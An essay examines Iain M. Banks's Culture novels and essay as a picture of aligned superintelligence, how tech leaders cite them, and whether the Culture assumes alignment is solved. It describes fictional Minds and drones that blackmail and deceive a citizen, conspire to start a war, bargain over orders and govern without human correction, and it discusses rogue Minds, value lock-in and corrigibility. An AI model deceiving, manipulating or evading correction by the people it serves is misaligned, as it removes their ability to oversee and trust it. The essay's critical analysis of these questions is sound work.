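# Iain M. Banks's Culture and its Minds as an image of aligned superintelligence

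## What Banks wrote about the Culture and its Minds

The Culture is a civilisation in the science fiction of the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013). It stretches across the galaxy, has no money or laws, and relies on enormously capable artificial intelligences, which Banks calls Minds, to look after ships and artificial worlds with billions of inhabitants. When people who build or debate AI call a machine they hope for "a Culture Mind", they roughly mean an AI that is far more capable than humans, holds most of the practical power, and uses it to give humans long, free and pleasant lives.

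Two terms from the AI debate help to unpack the phrase. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or humanity, would want. A Culture Mind is a superintelligence that is also aligned, at least towards the Culture's own citizens. (The "makers" half of the definition fits a little awkwardly, since for nearly all of the Culture's history other AIs have designed the new ones.)

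### The books and the essay

Banks wrote nine novels about the Culture, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. *The Player of Games* followed a year later, and *Use of Weapons* in 1990. Three more came out between 1996 and 2000: *Excession*, *Inversions* and *Look to Windward*. After a gap of eight years he returned to the Culture with *Matter*, then wrote *Surface Detail* (2010) and finally *The Hydrogen Sonata*, which appeared in 2012, the year before he died. He also published a story collection, *The State of the Art*, in 1991. In the Publishers Weekly interview *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012), Banks traced the Culture to 1974, when he was 20 and writing the first draft of *Use of Weapons*. Its hero, Zakalwe, was a ruthless and badly flawed mercenary, and Banks created the Culture because he wanted Zakalwe to be working for people who were demonstrably good. Banks told Roberts (2014),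 who interviewed him by email for a doctorate, that he was also reacting against the British science fiction he had read, which struck him as mostly miserable, and the American, which struck him as too right-wing.

The novels describe the Culture piecemeal. Banks gives an orderly account in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. He opens by admitting that the Culture exists only in his mind and his readers', then discusses its government, economics, technology, law and politics.

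### Thirty trillion people and no money

In the essay's history, seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago. Banks stresses that the founders lived on ships and space habitats. A habitat must be nearly self-sufficient to survive, so a distant state or company struggles to control it, while its inhabitants depend on one another and on the machinery that keeps them alive. He summarizes the result as "socialism within, anarchy without".

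By the time of the stories, the Culture has thirty trillion people. Only a fraction of a percent live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star. An Orbital spins roughly once a day, which creates both gravity and the cycle of day and night. A full Orbital has twenty times the Earth's surface and room for perhaps fifty billion people, so six hundred Orbitals could hold everyone. Other people live on starships, the largest of which are kilometres long and carry millions.

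A citizen normally lives three and a half to four centuries and spends three of them in the physical condition of someone in their mid-twenties. Most people can switch off pain, change sex over about a year, and release mood-altering drugs from their own glands at will. People die more by custom than from necessity. Some choose immortality, but most think death gives a life its shape and consider it bad manners to pretend otherwise.

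Banks was a socialist, and in the essay he states his personal conviction that a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and morally better, provided that the mass of citizens really take part in setting its goals. The Culture has gone beyond a planned economy. Its factories run on machines too simple to be conscious, which the Culture's AIs regard as glorified calculators, so production exploits nobody, human or machine. The remaining work is supervision, which is light and interesting enough to pass for a hobby, and the Culture adjusts the amount to how much people want to do. This matters because, as Banks saw it, people hate feeling useless as well as exploited. People also make art for pleasure, he told Roberts, knowing at the back of their minds that "almost any Mind could do it better".

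Some things are still scarce in the Culture. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs discusses an episode in *Look to Windward* where a composer is to give a premiere on an Orbital. Every resident could experience the concert in a flawless simulation, but they want seats in the stadium and start trading dinner invitations and even camping trips for tickets. The Orbital's Mind observes that they have reinvented money. Jacobs concludes that a society without scarcity may be impossible. That seems right about seats, prestige and other people's affection, but it doesn't affect Banks's claim about food, housing and goods.

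### Minds and drones

Every Culture starship above the interplanetary class is sentient. Its Mind is to the hull what a brain is to a body, and does most of its thinking in hyperspace, where light travels faster in Banks's invented physics. On an Orbital, the controlling AI, often a Mind, sits in the Hub, a structure at the centre of the ring and normally not attached to it. The Hub runs or helps to run transport, manufacturing and maintenance. It also connects calls, serves as library and information desk, directs arriving ships, and usually oversees the building of new land. Jacobs writes that every resident carries a terminal for putting questions and requests to the Mind, which watches over everyone to make sure they are content. A citizen can tell it to stop listening, and it appears to comply.

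A drone is an individual machine, much smaller than a Mind, with roughly human intelligence but not a human form. The Culture regards drones as people, and they vote like anyone else. Starships don't need drones or humans to run them, and Banks describes the status of both aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

### A ballot and a murder

Politics in the Culture consists of referendums. If the residents of one stretch of an Orbital grow tired of aircraft overhead, for example, any of them may propose a ballot at any time. Everyone, human or machine, who can reasonably claim to be affected by the outcome has one vote. They debate the issue on the public information network, where an individual can have the most influence. The Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans serve as liaison officers, usually by rota,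 with hardly any executive power, because one of the few rules the Culture keeps strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less access to it they should have.

So the citizens decide and a machine carries out the decision. Banks gives no procedure for cases where a Hub thinks the voters are wrong. He admits that there is a limit to what a ship with a single Mind can put to a vote, though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The most serious vote in the essay was on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats voted separately, and the losing minority declared itself neutral and split off. Many of its members never came back.

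Crime is rare, and the Culture has manners instead of a legal code. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations and finds sarcastic articles about themselves on the network. The worst offence is murder, which Banks defines as irretrievable brain-death or, for an AI, total loss of personality. The Culture offers the murderer treatment and assigns a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to make sure they never kill again. In *The Player of Games*, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, a citizen explains this to a foreigner and adds that a person with a slap-drone is not invited to many parties. Banks claims elsewhere in the essay that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. The offer of treatment fits that claim, but the slap-drone is harder to reconcile with it.

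The Culture's way of creating AIs leaves a small number of them with personality problems. These AIs may choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role, or supervised exile.

### Special Circumstances and the Empire of Azad

Contact is the Culture's service for finding and studying other civilisations and, where it thinks this prudent, interfering with them. Special Circumstances is its covert section. In his doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman says the two differ in kind: Contact is essentially diplomacy, and apparently anyone can join, while Special Circumstances picks an elite and runs missions such as regime change. In *Use of Weapons*, a Special Circumstances agent describes her territory as "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down.

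Banks defended the Culture's interference on statistical grounds. He told Roberts that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that its interference generally did good. Individual interventions can still fail. In the background to *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly builds up a reform movement against the caste system of a people called the Chelgrians, which leads to a civil war that kills billions. Banks called this "the Culture getting it wrong", and said that the Culture adds the lesson to its figures and intervenes more cautiously afterwards.

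*The Player of Games* shows one such operation from the inside, and Horová traces how it works in *The State at Play* (2022). Jernau Gurgeh, the Culture's most famous game player, is comfortable but bored on his home Orbital. The distant Empire of Azad is a brutal hierarchy that chooses its emperor through a tournament of an immensely complex game, also called Azad. A Special Circumstances drone shows Gurgeh the board and invites him to go, but he refuses. Then, in a public match against a gifted young opponent, he accepts illicit help from another drone, an acquaintance, which threatens to expose him unless he cooperates. Gurgeh goes, and spends the long voyage learning the game from the ship's Mind.

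Gurgeh beats one opponent after another on Azad. In a match against a judge, the loser faces castration. Before it ends, the drone accompanying Gurgeh shows him the secret television channels on which the empire's elite watch real torture and killing. He loses his scruples and wins. He goes on to the final, against the emperor. The night before it ends, the drone tells the emperor that the Culture will take the empire by force if the emperor loses. Facing defeat, the emperor abandons the rules, sets the venue on fire and orders a massacre. He and much of the ruling elite die, the drone shields Gurgeh, and the empire falls apart without an invasion.

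Gurgeh knows from the start that he is being blackmailed, that Special Circumstances wants him in the tournament, and that the game and the state are one thing. He does not know that the trip is meant to destroy that state, that his guided tour of its cruelties is a way of steering his play, or that his companion has turned the last match into an ultimatum. He learns about the ultimatum and the larger plan afterwards, but he never learns that his companion and the blackmailer were the same drone. An old drone friend who had worked with Special Circumstances did warn him that its Minds were "tricky. Devious. They're gamblers, too, and used to winning."

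The story is hard to reconcile with the essay's account of politics. Special Circumstances swears Gurgeh to secrecy about the mission and the existence of Azad, and citizens who have never heard of Azad cannot call a vote on it. Horová thinks the Culture uses the ends to justify the means, and doubts that the Azadians gained much, since a ship later tells Gurgeh that the Culture "didn't even bother" to go in and sort the place out. Norman disagrees that the Culture is an empire and sees Special Circumstances as a utopia trying to extend itself, though he grants that its methods seem to undermine what it stands for. They disagree far more about the Culture's motives than about its conduct. In this novel, agents of benevolent Minds blackmail one of the Culture's own citizens and successfully deceive him for what they consider a good cause.

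### The fiction as evidence

The books describe in detail one writer's idea of life under benevolent machines, including its unpleasant parts. The Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way, so the books are not evidence about how a real superintelligence would behave. Banks also did not follow the technical arguments closely. He told Roberts that AI was probably inevitable and that debates about its character were "jumping the gun".

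Banks's portrait of the Culture is also lopsided. Norman points out that *The Player of Games* is the only book in the series that spends a substantial stretch with a citizen living at home; the others follow people on the Culture's fringes. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks' Universe*, explains that the utopia had to fade into the background so that Banks could go on telling dark, pre-utopian stories. The case for the Culture's everyday happiness therefore rests heavily on Banks's own word in the essay, while the plots supply most of the lying and killing. The narrator of *The Player of Games*, who signs off with "Would I lie to you?", turns out to be the drone that manipulated Gurgeh, and it admits to having made up parts of the story.

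Banks openly favoured the Culture. When Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "Probably too much" and "La Culture: c'est moi." He also discussed the Culture with CNN's Linnie Rawlinson at the Lincoln Book Festival in 2008, in an interview that his publisher, Hachette, announced in *Iain Banks video interview on CNN.com* (2008). A blogger copied out his answer about living there in *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008): "Yes, I would, absolutely." He called the Culture his secular heaven.

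His one steady reservation about the Culture was Special Circumstances. In a 2010 interview with readers' questions, which GamesRadar+ republished as *From The Archives*, he said that good ends never require bad means, and wished the Culture kept to that principle better. This is hard to reconcile with the "dirty but justified work" he described to Roberts the same year. He was even more pessimistic about humans. He thought they were probably too xenophobic and aggressive to build even a modest utopia without altering their own genes, and he would have sided with the cynics if he were a betting man.

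## Who cites the Culture, and what they use it to say

Several leaders of the largest AI companies have publicly praised the Culture, though not all for the same reasons. Elon Musk talks mostly about its abundance and Dario Amodei about its values, while Demis Hassabis recommends it as a picture of the time after AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can).

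### Musk, from drone ships to the end of money

Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now also makes the chatbot Grok. He has borrowed names from Banks since at least 2015, when he named two of SpaceX's drone ships *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after starships in *The Player of Games*. Drone ships are uncrewed platforms at sea on which rocket boosters land. He also took "neural lace", Banks's term for a mesh inside the brain that connects it to computers, as a name for the sort of device he wanted his company Neuralink to develop.

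In June 2018 Musk also used Banks to describe his own politics, tweeting that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, 2025). Banks's own formula for the Culture was "socialism within, anarchy without", and Musk left out the socialism. The following year he recommended reading *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026) that the firm managing his private fortune is called Excession.

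In July 2026 Musk discussed the novels with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist and a sceptical reader of the books. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he predicts that AI and robots will soon supply more goods and services than people could consume, and concludes that "Money won't matter in 2036." He had already said in late 2025 and in January 2026 that money would stop mattering. He thinks work will become like gardening. The shop sells better vegetables, but some people enjoy growing their own, and their friends appreciate it at dinner. This is close to Banks's essay, where the little work that remains is treated as a hobby.

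Banks came up when Minton Beddoes asked how people who lost their jobs were going to live, and whether their anger might lead to revolution before the abundance arrived. Musk conceded that the road would be bumpy, then recommended the Culture books as the best vision of an AI future he knew. Minton Beddoes had started *Excession* because of him, and told him she didn't find that future very appealing, since humans had so little agency in it. Musk insisted that they had some. She then pointed out that Banks was a socialist with a very different political philosophy, and Musk replied that he wasn't sure he would "entirely agree with that". Banks was a socialist, but it is unclear whether Musk was disputing that or the claim that their philosophies differed.

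Minton Beddoes granted that the world might end up somewhere like the Culture, but she worried about how we would get there. Musk's plan is for the treasury to send people cheques, which he calls "universal high income". He expects this to cause no inflation as long as output grows faster than the supply of money. He also thinks it unlikely that humans will still be in control in ten years. When Minton Beddoes asked whether ordinary Americans should receive shares in companies like his, he talked about the taxes he pays, then said that controlling companies would stop mattering once AI was in charge. He still keeps more than 80 per cent of the votes in SpaceX, partly so that he can build a colony on Mars without shareholders complaining about quarterly results. In Banks's history, by contrast, the Culture's founders went to live in space habitats, which distant states and companies found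 hard to control.

Musk doesn't treat the Culture as a guarantee. He told Minton Beddoes that the risk from AI is not zero, that he can swing between exhilaration and terror within a day, and that he has decided to look on the bright side because he sees no way to stop the technology. The Economist remarks in its write-up of the conversation, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests". Musk sells AI and robots, so he does benefit if people imagine the result as the Culture, and that is a reason to be careful with his praise of Banks. He may also love the books, as the names of the drone ships suggest.

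The historian Ferguson (2026) disputes this forecast in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, telling readers to forget about effortless abundance and prepare for messy, unintended consequences.

### Amodei and the emperor's game

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how much good AI could do within five to ten years if everything went right. He ends the essay by discussing *The Player of Games*, and explains in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction. He writes that science fiction is one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future, and he considers it a bad sign that the genre is so closely tied to one narrow subculture.

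In his retelling, the game of Azad is so intricate that a player's strategy tends to reflect their political and philosophical outlook. Gurgeh comes from the Culture, whose principles are "not unlike those I've laid out here", and beats the emperor. He takes Gurgeh's victory to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive society.

Amodei then gives a reason to expect the same outside the novel. He argues that people's basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to dispute, and that they accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. Hardly anyone disputes that children shouldn't die of a preventable disease. From there it is a short step to saying that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and another to saying that people should band together to provide it. Almost everyone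 also agrees that people who attack others for no reason should be punished, and it is a short step from there to punishing people consistently. Amodei thinks that many such steps lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. In his view, humanity was already heading there, at least as a statistical tendency, and AI can get it there faster.

The argument has to rest on those intuitions, because Banks decided who won the game. The novel is awkward even as an illustration, since Special Circumstances blackmailed Gurgeh into playing and threatened the emperor with invasion. A reader could just as easily conclude that cooperative values win when they have a covert service and overwhelming force behind them. The destination doesn't quite match either, because the Culture has no laws and has outgrown the rule of law.

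Some readers have found a wish for machine rule in these paragraphs. A blogger, in *machina deus*, sees "a deep longing for a submission to gods" under the essay's numbers and footnotes, citing its title, taken from a poem, and its ending on the Culture. Boucher and McAvan quote the phrase about a winning strategy and explain that the Culture wins because it uses AI to cut short competition and violence. Amodei says neither. His ending doesn't mention the Minds, and the values he admires come from ordinary human intuitions, with AI only speeding up their progress. An earlier passage, on what might replace today's economy, would better support the blogger's case. There Amodei suggests a capitalist economy of AI systems that give humans resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment derived ultimately from human values. This is much closer to government by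 Minds, but he offers it as one of several possibilities and says that all of them have "tons of possible problems".

### Hassabis and the world after AGI

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and still runs it. He has publicly praised Banks since at least April 2018, when he tweeted that the Culture series was brilliant. Boucher and McAvan cite that tweet and a July 2023 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, and quote him calling the books "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". They report that he also used the series to explain AGI when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), saying it showed how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it.

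Hassabis uses Banks more loosely than Musk or Amodei does, since he attaches no date to the picture and draws no moral from it. But his own forecasts have come to resemble it. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that if people get the technology right, they will live in a "non-zero sum world" for the first time, drawing on the resources of the whole solar system and travelling to the stars, perhaps within ten to thirty years. He doubts that any economic system already tried would suit such a world, because people designed all of them for scarcity.

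Banks could have written most of that, but Hassabis left open the questions that Banks answered. He asked how the benefits would reach everyone instead of a few companies or nations, complained that economists were still looking for AI in the growth figures, and wanted philosophers to work on purpose and meaning. He didn't propose that machines should settle these questions. He would have preferred to build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, and he described the current race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever skimps on safety gains an advantage.

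The word "formative" is about as close as any of these readers comes to saying that Banks influenced him, and it falls far short of showing that a novel caused a decision. At Stanford, Hassabis traced his interest in AI to reading "probably too much" science fiction as a teenager, but also to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds and self-reference, and to biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. Someone who grew up reading those books could easily have founded an AI company without Banks. Musk told Minton Beddoes that he wanted the future of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, and that *Star Wars*, which he saw at about six, may have had a profound effect on him. Neural lace is the strongest candidate for direct influence, but the evidence shows only that Musk took a term and a way of explaining an idea. Public praise is good evidence of what people admire, or at least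 of what they want to be seen admiring. To show that the Culture changed what a company built, a historian would need more, such as an internal memo or a colleague who remembers the books coming up when the decision was made.

### Other names, and one doubtful one

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for A Year of Books, his public reading list. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" in connection with Amazon's planned television version of the Culture novels, which the company had cancelled by August 2020.

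Sam Altman of OpenAI often appears on the same lists, but the evidence for including him is much weaker. Boucher and McAvan's summary names him among the billionaires who have declared a preference for Banks, but their article says only that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture. It cites three of those commentators and nothing by Altman. In *Elon's Endgame*, the newsletter writer Stewartson (2026), a critic of the industry, lists prominent people who have recommended the series, including Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos, Amodei and Hassabis but not Altman. It seems safest to attribute the link to commentators rather than to Altman himself.

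Ordinary readers online often treat the Culture as a shared joke as well as a forecast. When Amodei's essay came out, a member of the discussion site MetaFilter posted it under the title *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024). A GSV, or General Systems Vehicle, is the largest class of Culture starship, and Banks's ships choose long, wry names like this one. The post introduces the Culture as a favourite of the site and quotes the passage about a winning strategy. The poster evidently expected readers to get the joke and understand that the essay's vision of AI might be a little too hopeful.

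### Have they misread a socialist?

In *Vox* in 2025 Constance Grady called Banks an "avowed hater of the super-rich", and critics have wondered what the super-rich see in him. After Musk's tweet about utopian anarchism, Stuart Kelly asked in *The Guardian* whether Musk had read any of the books. Carroll returned to the question in 2025, when Musk was calling himself "Dark MAGA" and wearing a hat with the message that Donald Trump was right about everything. Boucher and McAvan find it odd that people in the industry who oppose trade unions and favour a 72-hour working week admire a society without work or money.

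They connect this with an accusation by the novelist Charles Stross, who wrote in 2023 that tech billionaires had mistaken science fiction's cautionary tales for a road map. Stross was discussing other writers, including Robert Heinlein and Neal Stephenson, and his accusation doesn't fit Banks well. Banks wanted to live in the Culture and did not write it as a warning, so readers who find it attractive have understood him correctly.

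The complaint about politics is stronger, at least against Musk. Banks's case for a planned economy depended on the mass of citizens helping to set its goals. Musk accepts a world without money or compulsory work but leaves out the citizens' role in setting the goals. But this disagreement is about how to reach utopia and who should own the machines on the way, and a reader can love a novel without sharing its author's view of either. Musk evidently doesn't choose science fiction for its politics, since he also recommends Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a favourite of libertarians.

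Boucher and McAvan think there is a deeper problem in Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert section. They compare it to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to meet a threat. The Culture is tolerant and open, but when it meets a society that offends its values, it allows a secret elite to deceive and destroy. On their reading, Banks presents this ironically and expects readers to be troubled. A reader who misses the irony learns that manipulation is fine if the ends are good, and can apply the lesson to the present by concluding that the layoffs and the loss of democratic control are regrettable but that benevolent machines will make up for them.

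Their main example is *Excession*, in which an artefact from a far superior civilisation appears just as the Culture is having trouble with the Affront, a cruel and militaristic species. One group of Minds uses the artefact as bait to lure the Affront into a war. The artefact eventually withdraws, and in an epilogue Banks reveals that it was testing the locals, who failed. Boucher and McAvan point out that it never did to the Culture what the Culture did to the Affront. They then infer from the name of Musk's firm that he sees himself as the superior intellect, manipulating everyone for a goal only he can see. That is far too much to infer from a company name, since Musk may simply have liked the word. Stewartson goes further, suggesting that Musk has modelled his empire on the villain of *Surface Detail*, one of the novels he recommended in 2019. Even a close likeness wouldn't show that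 Musk had copied the character.

None of the admirers' statements mentions Special Circumstances. Amodei's passage best supports Boucher and McAvan's argument, though they don't use it this way. He presents the emperor's defeat as a triumph of cooperative values and leaves out the blackmail and the ultimatum. But leaving them out doesn't mean he approves of them, and a three-sentence summary of a novel has to omit nearly everything.

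Boucher and McAvan are more convincing when they make the weaker claim that a particular reading of Banks gives these people a ready-made image with which to describe and justify their plans, though fiction does not determine what they do. One danger they see is that the image takes the politics out of power, since it hardly matters who owns superintelligent machines now if those machines will govern everyone kindly. Something like this happened in Musk's interview with Minton Beddoes. She asked about jobs, anger and who would pay, and he answered partly by recommending some novels set after such questions had been settled. He then went on to talk about cheques and taxes.

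Another explanation doesn't require anyone to have misread Banks. The critic Alan Jacobs reads the Culture as a liberal utopia, built around individuals free to live as they please. If he is right, a socialist can admire its equality and an entrepreneur its lack of rules, and both will have found something Banks put there. Amodei's list of democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values is also liberal. Minton Beddoes is harder to explain this way. She told Musk that The Economist stands for classical liberal values, including individual freedom and a distrust of concentrated power, but she was the one in the room who didn't want to live in the Culture.

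## Does the Culture assume that alignment is already solved?

The obvious objection to holding up the Culture as a good future is that its machines have already turned out well, and Banks never explains how that happened. By his chronology, the Culture is about nine thousand years old and had AIs from roughly the time it moved into space, so the novels begin thousands of years after the period that matters most to anyone building a superintelligence now. In his essay, Banks calls the Culture's formation an untold story, harder and more troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest and too complicated to relate. He told Roberts that he had left things open in case he wanted to set a story in that period, but suspected that only the fully formed Culture interested him.

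In the essay, everything could go wrong when ships and habitats break away from the states and companies that control them, but the danger comes from people. Banks expects such revolts to fail at first and eventually succeed, because the rebels need to win only once while the forces of repression have to win every time. The AIs appear at about the same time and help the humans survive. Banks doesn't discuss the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence might also need to win only once, which might turn the odds against humans.

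### Banks's reasons, and a machine that counts sand

Banks did have reasons for expecting friendly machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a good test of them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is named after the two axes of a graph, which vary independently. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

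One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If it became a thousand times more intelligent, it would count faster, invent better sensors and perhaps clear away the hotels, but its greater intelligence would give it no reason to want anything else. It could understand why people object to losing the hotels and use that understanding to outwit them.

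The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence will be unkind, or even that it probably will be. Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral truths which would move any fully rational being, but he argues that a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in that sense. We therefore can't infer that a machine is kind just because it is very intelligent, and Banks's arguments need checking for that inference.

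Banks's most modest argument hardly depends on alignment being solved. He admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their creators, but thinks it "quite possible" that they would agree to further the aims of the civilisation that made them. Bostrom could accept that. But the sand-counter might also agree for as long as it needed people to supply its electricity, so an AI's agreement is little reassurance unless we know why it agrees. Banks also imagines a rather mild alternative to cooperation, in which the machines ignore us. He doesn't consider machines that have nothing against us but need the island.

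In the same sentence, Banks remarks in an aside that the design of the AIs' software may help to make them cooperative. This is his best argument, because under the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence can have kind goals as readily as any others, provided that somebody puts them in. But working out how to do that is the whole alignment problem, and Banks covers it in about a dozen words. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans, even for people who know how to build one. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand than one with human-like values.

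Banks does say what the Culture's AIs are built to want. Their designers, nearly always other AIs, work within very broad limits, which require an AI to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to find its own thinking rewarding. Banks doesn't list kindness to humans. A desire to live doesn't make an AI kind, since Bostrom points out that almost any long-term goal, even counting sand, gives a machine a reason to survive. The desires for experience and understanding are more attractive, but a machine can study people without wishing them well. Banks even says that in the AIs the desire to experience largely replaces the human need to feel useful. He presumably expected their kindness to come from the Culture's moral aims, which they share, but that brings the argument back to their software.

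Banks's last argument is that an AI would find it mad and, worse, boring to turn the whole universe into copies of a von Neumann machine, a device that builds copies of itself. Such a machine could in principle do this if nobody stopped it, but Banks asks "where is the fun in that?" He thinks interest comes from the unknown, and a uniform universe would have nothing unknown left.

But boredom is a motive like any other, and a machine that wants copies has no reason to tire of them. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the mistake of assuming that other minds share our motives. Old pulp magazine covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently never asked whether a giant bug would. Banks liked variety and jokes, and gave the same tastes to "any self-respecting AI". Even if he was right, an AI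 could find a universe without people endlessly interesting.

Banks partly recognizes the difficulty. He allows that runaway copying machines occasionally appear in the galaxy, probably by accident, but says they don't last long against beings with "a more rounded wit", who would rather adjust the machines' software and make friends with them. This answer is sensible, but it relies on other superintelligences that are already friendly and stronger than the machines.

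Musk has come to a similar view. He told The Economist in July 2026 that the most important thing for safety is to make an AI "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that he thinks such an AI will foster humanity. Curiosity might well give an AI a reason to keep some humans around, but not to care how they felt, just as a researcher can be curious about laboratory mice without caring how they feel. Just before this, Musk made the more promising suggestion that people should try to make sure AI has good values, cares about humanity and wants us to be happy. If they managed that, they wouldn't need to rely on its curiosity.

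### Minds that leave and Minds that lie

The novels give less reason than the essay to expect intelligence to lead to good values. Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, notes that one explanation in the books for the Minds' goodness is that they are too clever to be anything else. He argues that cleverness can't be the explanation, because the same books contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values. He also points to the Eccentrics, Minds that no longer fully share the Culture's common values.

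A passage in *Look to Windward* supports him. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) describes a long digression there on building Minds, according to which they always reflect the core traits and assumptions of the society that made them, however far their thinking surpasses their makers'. Some civilisations have tried to build a "perfect AI", one with no cultural baggage. It always Sublimes at once, leaving the material universe for a higher form of existence. The Culture, almost alone, takes this nearly as a personal insult.

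So in Banks's own universe, an intelligence without inherited values doesn't stay to look after anybody. The Minds are kind because the Culture put its values into them, which is much closer to Bostrom's view than to the argument from boredom. Banks differs from Bostrom, though, in having every unbiased AI want the same thing, which is odd if intelligence and goals vary independently. It also isn't clear why a machine with no values would leave.

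*Excession* shows that Minds that do have the Culture's values can still conspire to start a war. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang, loosely connected with Special Circumstances, manages the response to a perfectly black sphere that is apparently older than the universe and defeats every attempt to probe it. Some members of the group think it a moral duty to stop the Affront, a species that practises systematic sadism on its subject peoples and on its own females and young males. They lure the Affront into a war by manipulating it into breaking into a store of mothballed Culture warships and using the fleet to claim the sphere.

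The Gang has meanwhile sent for the *Sleeper Service*, a huge ship that has nominally left the Culture as an Eccentric. The ship agrees to go on condition that a particular man comes aboard, because it hopes to reconcile him with a former lover who has lived alone on the ship for forty years. As the stolen fleet approaches, the *Sleeper Service* produces 80,000 remote-controlled warships. The sphere responds with a wave of destructive energy, which stops only when the ship sends the sphere a complete copy of its mind. The sphere then vanishes, and the brief war ends.

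Banks compared some of these Minds to barbarian kings who have heard there is gold in the hills. Jacobs's remark in The New Atlantis that no Mind ever harms a person is hard to reconcile with Minds that set out to start a war. But the conspirators still hated cruelty, as the rest of the Culture does, and disagreed with it about what they were allowed to do to stop it. Checking only their final goals would probably not have revealed a problem with any of them.

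### Did the founders lock their values in?

Boris the Brave says that in *Excession* Minds occasionally drift far enough to go rogue, and the Culture destroys them. If so, the Minds haven't solved alignment either, since they can't or won't inspect one another well enough to catch a rogue before it acts. He infers that misaligned Minds mostly behave because they know they would lose a fight. On his reading, the Culture has value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is so entrenched that nobody can change it, and the original Minds maintain it through physical strength and monitoring. He thinks this explains some of the Culture's odd habits, such as refusing to Sublime even though it has reached the level of technology at which other civilisations do.

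In his essay, he deliberately reads against Banks's intention and rules out the needs of the plot as an explanation. His memory of *Excession* is also a little shaky. When a reader asked about a ship he had mentioned, he admitted that an AI had made it up while he was reminding himself of the plot, and he deleted the line. Still, the conspiracy supports his point about inspection, because the other Minds failed to stop it before the fighting began.

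The claim about force is weaker. The Peace faction left the Culture over the Idiran War and nobody forced it to return, and Eccentrics can leave too. Customs inside the Culture have also changed a lot. Banks mentions eras in which people lived mostly in virtual worlds or redesigned their children's bodies. The basic values do seem to have lasted, but Bostrom offers an explanation that needs hardly any force. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them from changing. An AI designing its successor has much the same reason to pass them on. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that alters its goals so that others will trust it, but the general tendency would make the first generation of Minds, whose story Banks left untold, matter enormously.

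Banks's defenders can fairly reply that he never claimed the process was perfect, since the Culture routinely redesigns the few AIs that come out flawed, limits their roles or exiles them. This makes alignment a matter of upkeep, with regular failures, which is more believable than a flawless invention. The routine works because flawed AIs are few and sound ones surround them. It couldn't have worked for the first AIs, because there were no sound Minds yet to catch their faults.

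### Who can overrule a Mind?

People who want an aligned superintelligence may want an AI that accepts correction, so that humans can overrule it, retrain it or switch it off even when it disagrees. Or they may want an AI that governs well on its own judgement and that humans have no need to correct. The difference hardly matters while the AI's values are good, but if they are slightly wrong, people can find and fix the mistake only if the AI accepts correction.

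The Minds govern on their own judgement. They carry out the results of ballots, and even the arrogant ones make a show of listening, but Banks describes no way for citizens to redesign or remove a Mind. One Mind, the *Sleeper Service*, bargains over its orders. When the Mind in charge of the Orbital in *Look to Windward* decides to destroy itself, it first makes sure, as Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis, that a successor it has chosen will take over. This is considerate, but the Mind is still deciding who will govern billions of people.

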